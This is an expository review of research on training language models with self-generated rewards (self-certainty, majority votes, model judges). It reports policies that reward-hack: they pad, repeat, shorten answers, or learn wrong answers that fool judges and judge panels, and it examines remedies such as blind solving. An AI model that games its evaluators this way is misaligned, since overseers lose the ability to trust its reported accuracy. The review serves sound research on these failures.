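When a developer uses a model's own confidence or votes as a training reward, each update makes high-scoring answers more common, and the updated model then produces the next round of scores. No step in this loop depends on whether the answers are correct. Wrong scores can therefore harm the model, which they wouldn't do if they were only used to grade fixed answers. Accuracy on labelled tests still usually rises at first, but in most experiments it later falls, often below its starting level.

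### The rewards and one training step

He et al. compare five internal rewards. Below, V is the number of tokens the model can choose from, and p is the probability it gives to one of them at one position in the answer.

- Self-certainty: the average over positions of −(1/V) × the sum of ln(V × p) over all tokens
- Negative entropy: the average over positions of the sum of p × ln p over all tokens
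- Average log-probability: the average over positions of ln p for the token the model wrote
- Probability: the product of p over the tokens the model wrote
- Majority vote: 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, and 0 otherwise

A model with only four tokens is enough to show how the first two behave at a single position.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
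|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −1.39 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.27 | −0.79 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | −0.17 |

In a four-token vocabulary, a model that splits its probability about evenly between two tokens scores higher on both measures than one that gives 70% to a single token, because the first model gives the other two tokens almost no probability. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so with a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, it mostly measures how close to zero the unlikely tokens' probabilities are.

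Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that trains a model on self-certainty alone. It uses a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. In the earlier vote on the divisors of 360, eleven of the sixteen answers got a reward of 1 and five got 0. The rest of the training step goes like this:

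1. GRPO computes the average reward, 0.69, and the standard deviation, 0.46.
2. It subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is +0.67 for each of the eleven and −1.48 for each of the five.
3. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.
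4. The new policy writes the answers for the next step, and those answers decide the next vote.

If the eleven had agreed on 22, every number in these steps would be the same. If all sixteen had agreed, every advantage would be zero and the question would not affect the update. When the reward is self-certainty, the question still affects the update after the answers agree, because two answers almost never have exactly the same self-certainty and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences.

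### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues derive what majority-vote training does to a single question. They start from the formula for the best policy under a reward and a penalty, and take the previous round's model as the reference. If a share p of the policy's answers agree with the majority, the ideal update gives

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing the new share by what remains gives the odds:

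new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

The log-odds of the majority answer therefore rise by 1/β in each round, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. The other answers' shares all shrink by the same factor. With β = 1 and three competing answers, the shares change as follows.

| Round | Majority answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
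| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

Accuracy on this question rises from 45% to 94% if the majority answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is correct. Over a whole set of questions, complete sharpening would make a single answer exactly as accurate as a majority vote by the untrained model.

The theorem says that the majority's share converges to 1 at a geometric rate. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes progress. In the main text, progress means only that the share rises in each round, which is too weak. A share that rises from 45% by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on never passes 65%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal one. Near the end, each round then multiplies the remaining share by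 at most

1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1, this is 0.37 if every update is ideal and 0.94 if each update covers a tenth of the distance. The theorem's rate, e^(−1/β), holds only for ideal updates.

If the penalty used the original model as its reference instead of the previous one, the majority answer in the table would stop at 69%. But developers use much smaller values of β. He and colleagues left out the penalty in most runs, and when they added one with a β of 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They think the reward and the penalty worked against each other and made training less steady. A simpler reason may be that, under the formula, a β of 0.005 allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200 even with a fixed reference.

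To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 answers per vote. On each problem, the same answer stayed the most common throughout training, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Ordinary runs use about eight answers per vote, so chance affects the result more. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the second wins 26% of eight-answer votes.

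He and colleagues only sketch a proof for the other rewards, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty because a more probable answer need not have a higher self-certainty. The theorem also treats each question separately, but in a real model an update for one question changes the weights used to answer all the others.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training on true labels. Then accuracy fell while the share of answers agreeing with the majority kept rising, a failure called policy collapse. It differs from model collapse, the loss of quality in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output.

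The experiments varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per question for all five rewards. Nearly every setting ended in decline. A run that combined the most stable choices collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. Voting over more answers led to earlier collapse, and it can't correct the result when the model's favoured answer is wrong. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted for the full pass through the data with eight or fewer.

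In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right in two of the 25 runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original top answer.

Each reward can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the answer, and these determine how training fails.

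- The probability reward led to very short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a product of only 0.37.
- Average log-probability and negative entropy led to repetition. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.3. If the model adds 300 tokens of easily predicted repetition, averaging −0.01, the overall average improves to −0.08.
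- Self-certainty and majority voting led to a slower decline. A vote looks only at the final answer, so padding or shortening the text does not directly change the reward.

Zhao and colleagues also saw the first two failures. Answers shrank rapidly when the reward was the summed log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order as the probability reward, and grew too long when it was the averaged log-probability. With negative entropy as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating a single character, whatever the question.

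### Small sets and test-time training

Training on majority votes does not always collapse. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems, it remained stable for all 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. They saw the same difference in three repetitions each with 32 and 512 problems, where only the runs with 512 collapsed, and all three did.

Their explanation is that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and the model trained on 512 had about twice that. This difference is modest, given that the first run stayed stable and the second collapsed. The way GRPO works may explain more. With 32 questions per step, a model trained on a set of 32 sees every question 600 times in 600 steps. Its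 answers to each question soon become unanimous, so the advantages drop to zero and the model stops changing. A larger set continues to include questions on which the sampled answers disagree.

Test-time training uses this stability by training a model on the questions it has to answer, without their labels. On 40 competition problems, both the vote and the true accuracy rose and then levelled off. The largest gains He and colleagues report are on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition.

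| Model | Untrained, majority of 1,024 answers | After majority-vote training, single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Pure sharpening can do no better than the untrained model's majority vote, so it could not have produced the results in the second column. Some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right during training, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. The most likely cause is that training on some questions changed the answers to others. He and colleagues observed such an effect directly when they trained the model on single problems where the highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

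The larger model's 17-point gain is too big to be sampling noise, since each figure after training is an average over 32 answers to each problem. But the gain amounts to about five problems, and both models were pretrained on a lot of maths. He et al. mention concerns that some models had already seen test problems.

One experiment trained a model on 32 problems selected so that nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. Training pushed the model towards those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved. Correct votes can't explain this gain, so something else in the training must have helped, such as more consistent formatting or less random wording.

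### Intuitor and the studies that contradict it

Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition maths problems. On MATH500, a set of similar problems, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct maths answers lowered it to 8.5%.

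They also report that self-certainty resists reward hacking as long as the current policy computes it. When a frozen copy of the original model computed it instead, the policy learned after about 100 steps to add an already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. The difference is surprising because a frozen scorer is more independent of the policy than one that changes with it.

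Later experiments did not support this. *No Free Lunch: Rethinking Internal Feedback for LLM Reasoning* (Yanzhi Zhang and others, 2025) used the same 7,500 problems and the same number of problems per update, and the models it tested included the same 3-billion-parameter model. With self-certainty or either of two entropy measures as the reward, accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually below the untrained model's. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero.

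One of Lu and colleagues' examples closely resembles the question about 360. Late in training, the model was asked to list the divisors of 284. It worked out that 284/2 = 142, but then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors without including 142. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 at the best point in training. The repeated checking may have raised the score, since text that has already appeared is easy to predict.

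*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards across Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra maths pretraining, on maths and science.

| Study | Training | Result with self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
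| Zhao and colleagues | Several model families, mostly on 7,500 maths problems, 50 to 117 steps | Gains lasted to the end of the main runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small Qwen models, same problems | Peak near step 20, then decline |
| Lu and colleagues | Two Qwen models and one Llama model, maths | Early gains, then decline, to zero for two models |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one pass through 17,000 maths problems | Small gains, slow decline |
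| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, 1,024 problems, three subjects | Collapse in every setting |

The length of training accounts for part of the disagreement. Intuitor's main runs on small models lasted 58 steps, and its results suggest that performance peaked early. Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH after 10 steps, but 79.2% and 61.2% at the end of training. When the model was trained with true answers instead, its scores continued to rise, from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, training with majority voting improved Qwen2.5-3B on science problems before the model collapsed after 500 steps, so a shorter experiment would have looked like a success.

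But Qwen3-1.7B reached zero by step 80, while Intuitor's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models trained smoothly for 117 steps. Training settings also matter. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models collapsed at the start of training under their original recipe, solving the given problem and then going on to an unrelated one. They fixed this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question. At the higher learning rate, the 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly and then got worse. It isn't clear whether the lower rate prevented this decline or only delayed it past the end of the run.

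The model's starting point seems to matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy continued to rise for Qwen2.5-Math, while instruction-tuned models gained little from any of the rewards. Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model to learn from majority votes by first fine-tuning it on 43,500 maths problems with written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only their final solutions did not work. An earlier round of pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths text strengthened the effect. The researchers had discarded any reasoning that led to a wrong final answer, so external feedback had already shaped the model before it trained on votes.

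He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to forecast how much a model would gain from training on true labels. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from true labels, and the forecast took less than a fifth of the computation. The forecast does require true labels, although He and colleagues say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones.

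Stopping training when accuracy peaks runs into the same difficulty, because the reward is still rising at that point and only a labelled test reveals that accuracy has begun to fall. Lu and colleagues tried to make the reward more robust. In their method, SIF, an answer earns a reward only if its self-certainty exceeds that of most other answers to the same question at nearly every level, from its most certain tokens to its least certain ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% in the middle of training to 71.1% at the end with SIF, and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. SIF slowed the decline considerably but did not stop it, and the models had at most a few billion parameters.

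### Gains over a proper baseline

Some of the most impressive early gains come from a low starting point. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Training with Intuitor raised this to 71.1%, and training on true answers instead raised it to 74.7%. Intuitor's 58 updates used no true answers, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model school maths. The untrained model responded to the chat-style prompt with repetitive nonsense, and training taught it to give a readable answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute most of the early improvement in their runs to better instruction-following, with only a small gain in reasoning. A fairer baseline would be the untrained model with a prompt format it can handle.

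Not just any reward produces such gains, though. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded answers at random, Qwen2.5-3B got much worse.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined another baseline, how much a model appears to improve without training. They tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 maths problems, always choosing the most probable token. In the second test, the model solved six problems it had previously failed and failed nine it had previously solved. Choosing tokens this way should produce identical answers, but servers process many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, the number of problems whose marks changed between a pair of tests fell from 16 to 4.

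Even with many samples, a researcher can't reliably identify problems the model "could not solve before". Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 60 AIME problems. The model never solved 25 of them, but in a second round of 128 answers it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. This is unsurprising, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

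Requiring two correct answers instead of one excluded all seven problems, since each had been answered correctly only once, but it still allowed false gains. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as newly solved. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 answers per problem, and tested each problem for a statistically significant rise in accuracy. When they treated each of the eleven evaluations in turn as a "trained" model and compared it with the other ten, the test found no gains.

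They then compared several ways of fine-tuning the model on a separate set of problems, always for three rounds and with similar amounts of data. One method trained the model on its own solutions that agreed with its majority vote, another on its own solutions that reached the true answer, and a third on correct solutions by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. The last column counts gains on the 22 problems that the model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts before fine-tuning.

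| Source of the training solutions | Change in AIME accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, true answer (one run) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Stronger model's correct solutions (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The majority-vote runs gained less than one point on average, and one of them made the model worse. Using true answers to select the model's own solutions hardly did better. In this experiment, new solutions from a stronger model helped, and the source of the labels made little difference. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, however, the advantage of the stronger model's solutions was not statistically significant. Training was brief and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the result does not rule out the larger gains reported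 for longer reinforcement learning.

A model can also get worse at some problems while its average accuracy rises. Of 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them only some of the time, 88 went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved after training on majority votes. After training on the model's own correct solutions, 106 did, although average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Repeated tests of the untrained model produced about 8 such changes.

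Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. In their AIME experiment, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. In one run, the votes showed no sign of the collapse. Between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed the collapse, the accuracy of the majority answers on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the votes became more unanimous, while the share of test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

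## Training experiments: reward from a model acting as judge

Unlike a vote, a judge model evaluates the whole response, so it can penalize repetition or a faulty step, and it can grade essays and proofs. But training against a judge also rewards any mistakes the judge accepts, so a policy can earn more reward either by improving its answers or by writing wrong answers that look right to the judge.

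### From AI feedback to self-rewarding models

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model's verdicts to train a chatbot to avoid harmful replies. The researchers started from a chatbot that had already been trained to be helpful using human ratings. The chatbot answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply against a principle drawn at random from a short written list, and rewrote it. After fine-tuning a model on the rewritten replies, the researchers had a model compare pairs of replies and pick the better one according to a principle. They used these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, to train a scoring model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

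Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. They were outside the training loop, although they reported preferences, not facts. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the workers who supplied the older labels had rewarded evasiveness.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made one model both policy and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades ranked the responses as people had. Then they ran two rounds of these steps:

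1. The model writes four responses to each new request.
2. It grades each response from 0 to 5 three times, and the average becomes the response's score.
3. The best and worst responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. GPT-4 picked the winners, so these figures are model-graded too. Maths and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that such methods do poorly on maths, and proposes grading each step of a solution instead.

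The gains may also be short-lived. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on a model's verdicts for three rounds. In the third round, its win rate fell from about 22% to 20% on one measure and to 17% on another. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed.

### An audit hidden from the judge

If GPT-4 and the training judge favour the same qualities, a rising win rate could mean that answers are getting better or only more persuasive. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, therefore trained models on school maths problems from GSM8K, where a program can check each final answer against an answer key. Zhou did not show the key to the judge or use it in training.

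The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that training could exploit.

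On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. True accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model now solved nearly every problem.

The judge and the policy were the same model, so the judge might have become more lenient during training. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the original judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

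Another control used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's scores and the true scores changed by less than one point, so DPO alone did not cause the inflation.

### The gap and its ceiling

The formula for a judge's expected pass rate also gives the judge–truth gap. With s for the judge's sensitivity, f for its false-positive rate and θ for the policy's true accuracy,

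gap = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Before training, f was 0.651, s was 0.964 and θ was 0.209, which gives a gap of 0.515 − 0.008, or 51 points. In one run, f then rose to 0.906 while the other two values hardly changed, and the gap grew to about 72 points. The final gap averaged 74 points over three runs. More than two thirds of it existed before training, and training added about 23 points.

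The gap cannot exceed 1 − θ, because f is a pass rate and cannot exceed 1. This bound follows from arithmetic alone, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close the gap comes to the bound.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
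| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

With reasoning on, the gap was small mostly because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of them, so a small gap doesn't mean a judge is good at catching errors. This row comes from a single run on a modified version of the maths problems. On TruthfulQA, the judge slightly underrated the policy, and Zhou found no sign of reward hacking.

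Low-accuracy policies didn't always learn to fool their judges. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the model's accuracy was about 24%. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but didn't rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who ran the experiment once could have seen either result.

### Wrong answers that fool other judges

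A policy might learn quirks of its own judge that another model would not share. Zhou had other models grade the Qwen3-4B policy's answers without any further training. The results are from one run on the full test set.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Youden's J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
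| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge, including those from other companies, accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Llama's fall in J overstates this effect, because about half of the fall came from rejecting more correct answers. Its sensitivity, which is J plus the false-positive rate, fell from 75% to 65%.

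The unanimous panel accepted 581 wrong answers. It would have accepted about 497 if its members' errors had been independent, so correlation increased the number of failures, as it did with the untrained panels. But most of the failures occurred because each member accepted at least 57% of the wrong answers.

Zhou also gives a mathematical reason to expect panels to fail. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, and an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection, then more plausible wrong answers pass more often, whether the panel requires one vote, a majority or a unanimous vote. The argument assumes that all the judges respond to a single quality, plausibility, which would not be true of a judge that ran the calculation.

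Using the panel as the training reward did not help. True accuracy stayed the same, while the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

The problem can also occur without changing a model's weights. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected the ones it judged correct. The judge–truth gap for the selected program grew from 20 points with one candidate to 59 with sixteen, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely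 than before.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

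The 1.2% figure comes from the subset of 128 questions, on which the policy gave about 90 wrong answers, so it represents about one answer. A stricter version on the full test set is better evidence. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and a program then compared the two answers. This procedure accepted 1.0% to 1.2% of more than 1,000 wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

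Why it works is simple. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It therefore has to be wrong itself, so

f ≤ 1 − c

where c is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Zhou puts the judge's accuracy at 93%, which limits f to 7%. The observed rate is lower still because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem often differ. The judge told to recompute accepted ten times as many wrong answers as this limit allows, so the policy's answer must have influenced its verdicts despite the instruction.

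The same reasoning makes the check depend on the judge's ability to solve the problem. A correct answer passes only if the judge also finds it. A judge that could solve half the questions would reject about half of the correct answers, and its limit on false positives would be 50%. Used as a reward, the check would penalise a policy for solving problems that the judge couldn't.

On the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap for the best of sixteen programs from 38 to 23 points. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the weaker 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

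On the maths problems, Zhou's set-up was unusually favourable to the remedy. The policy was wrong 80% of the time because it had to answer without extended reasoning, although the same model could solve 93% of the problems under better conditions. In ordinary training, a policy's remaining mistakes are more likely to be on questions that are also hard for the judge, so c on those questions may be far below the judge's overall accuracy.

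Longer reasoning may also explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problem could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that graded a visible answer could write only 256.

Zhou also used the blind-solving judge as the training reward for Qwen3-4B. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three short runs, so the policy had not learned to inflate its score by getting wrong answers accepted. But its accuracy at maths hardly changed.

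The study has a single author, its largest model has 14 billion parameters, and most of its training experiments use school maths. Matching also needs a short final answer, and Zhou leaves open how a judge could commit to its own version of an essay or a long proof before grading another.

### Better judges and larger gaps in ability

A separate set of experiments avoids some of these limits. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) used GRPO and frozen judges to train models that wrote out their working. The models were the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct and responded without reasoning first. The reward came from the probability it assigned to "Yes" over "No".

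Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose more than four points during training. The judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The table covers the seven pairings with the smaller policy. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

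| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

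The policy solved the problems only as well after training with the best judge as it had before, and it lost most of its ability to solve them when trained with the weakest judges.

Even the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, missed simple errors. In one problem, the larger policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

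Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had kept it from improving. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The short training run may therefore explain why the smaller policy didn't improve under the judges, but it doesn't explain the steep drops in accuracy under the weaker judges, because accuracy didn't drop when the policy was trained on true answers.

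A developer who monitored only the training samples could have missed this. At step 50, two policies trained against Qwen2.5-3B had gained 13 and 23 points in accuracy on randomly sampled answers to the held-out problems. Most of the gain came from sharpening, in which a policy puts more probability on outputs it already favored. When the policies always chose the most probable token, their accuracy had changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

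The experiments tested whether the judge's own quality or its advantage over the policy determines how badly training fools it. Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. Judges with a higher initial AUC were also fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the final degree of fooling. The correlation between the judge's advantage over the policy and the final degree of fooling was weaker, at −0.30, and compatible with zero.

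The 3-billion-parameter judge began accepting wrong answers sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though it had a larger advantage over its 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the larger judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter policy. After about 26 steps, the smaller judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected, while the larger judge took 90 steps to reach that point. This suggests that a larger advantage over the policy didn't make a judge last longer.

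With only 12 pairings, however, Wang could not statistically separate the two explanations. Size alone isn't enough to choose a judge either, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the models they supervise.

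### A verifier trained on expert marks

The judges in these failures were general-purpose models following a prompt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge to find faults in mathematical proofs and used it to train a proof writer. Proofs are hard to check automatically because a correct final result can follow from faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to match.

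Mathematicians scored an initial set of model-written proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor flaws and 0 for fatal ones. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. With this reward alone, the verifier could have earned the maximum by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the faults. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real.

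The proof writer had to submit a proof with its own assessment and score. When the format was right, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

When the verifier scores a proof 0, the writer earns 0.24 if it also scored the proof 0 and described the faults accurately, and nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. A good proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, but so does a bad proof with a confident assessment if the verifier and the meta-verifier both wrongly give full marks. The formula therefore rewards honest assessments only to the extent that these two judges can detect false ones.

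As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on newly labelled proofs. In the last two rounds, models supplied all the new labels. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults the verifier reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no reported fault was confirmed. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

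Human experts also graded the final results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This is strong evidence that training with a model as judge can work on problems that can't be graded by matching answers. It's weaker evidence for the reward alone, because the system also searched extensively at test time. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

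Other results in the paper were graded by the same verifier that had trained the proof writer. The proof writer outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this grading on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition. That comparison has the same weakness as grading search results with Umbrela after using Umbrela to reorder them, and the experts' marks are much better evidence.

The final verifier learned from outside labels on both proofs and analyses and was retrained as the proofs changed. Neither was true of the judges that Zhou and Wang tested. Requiring that many analyses find no fault may have helped too, but Zhou's results with a unanimous panel show that strict voting among untrained judges is not enough.

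### Criticism from a model, reward from the answer key

Wu and Raghunathan used a model's judgment as feedback rather than as the reward. Their verifier, trained to imitate a copy of itself that could see reference solutions, had already improved answers without changing the model that wrote them. They then trained that model, Qwen3-8B, to use the criticism. It wrote a solution, received comments from the frozen verifier and tried again, and the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the true one. Bad comments could therefore make the task harder but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

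The experiment started with a model that ordinary training on true answers could no longer improve. After training with the verifier's comments, the model's first attempts were right 14.7% of the time on the hardest maths problems, up from 10.7%, and 47.7% on a somewhat easier group, up from 36.7%. The model received no comments before these attempts, so it had learned more than how to follow corrections. The same amount of further training without comments produced no gain.

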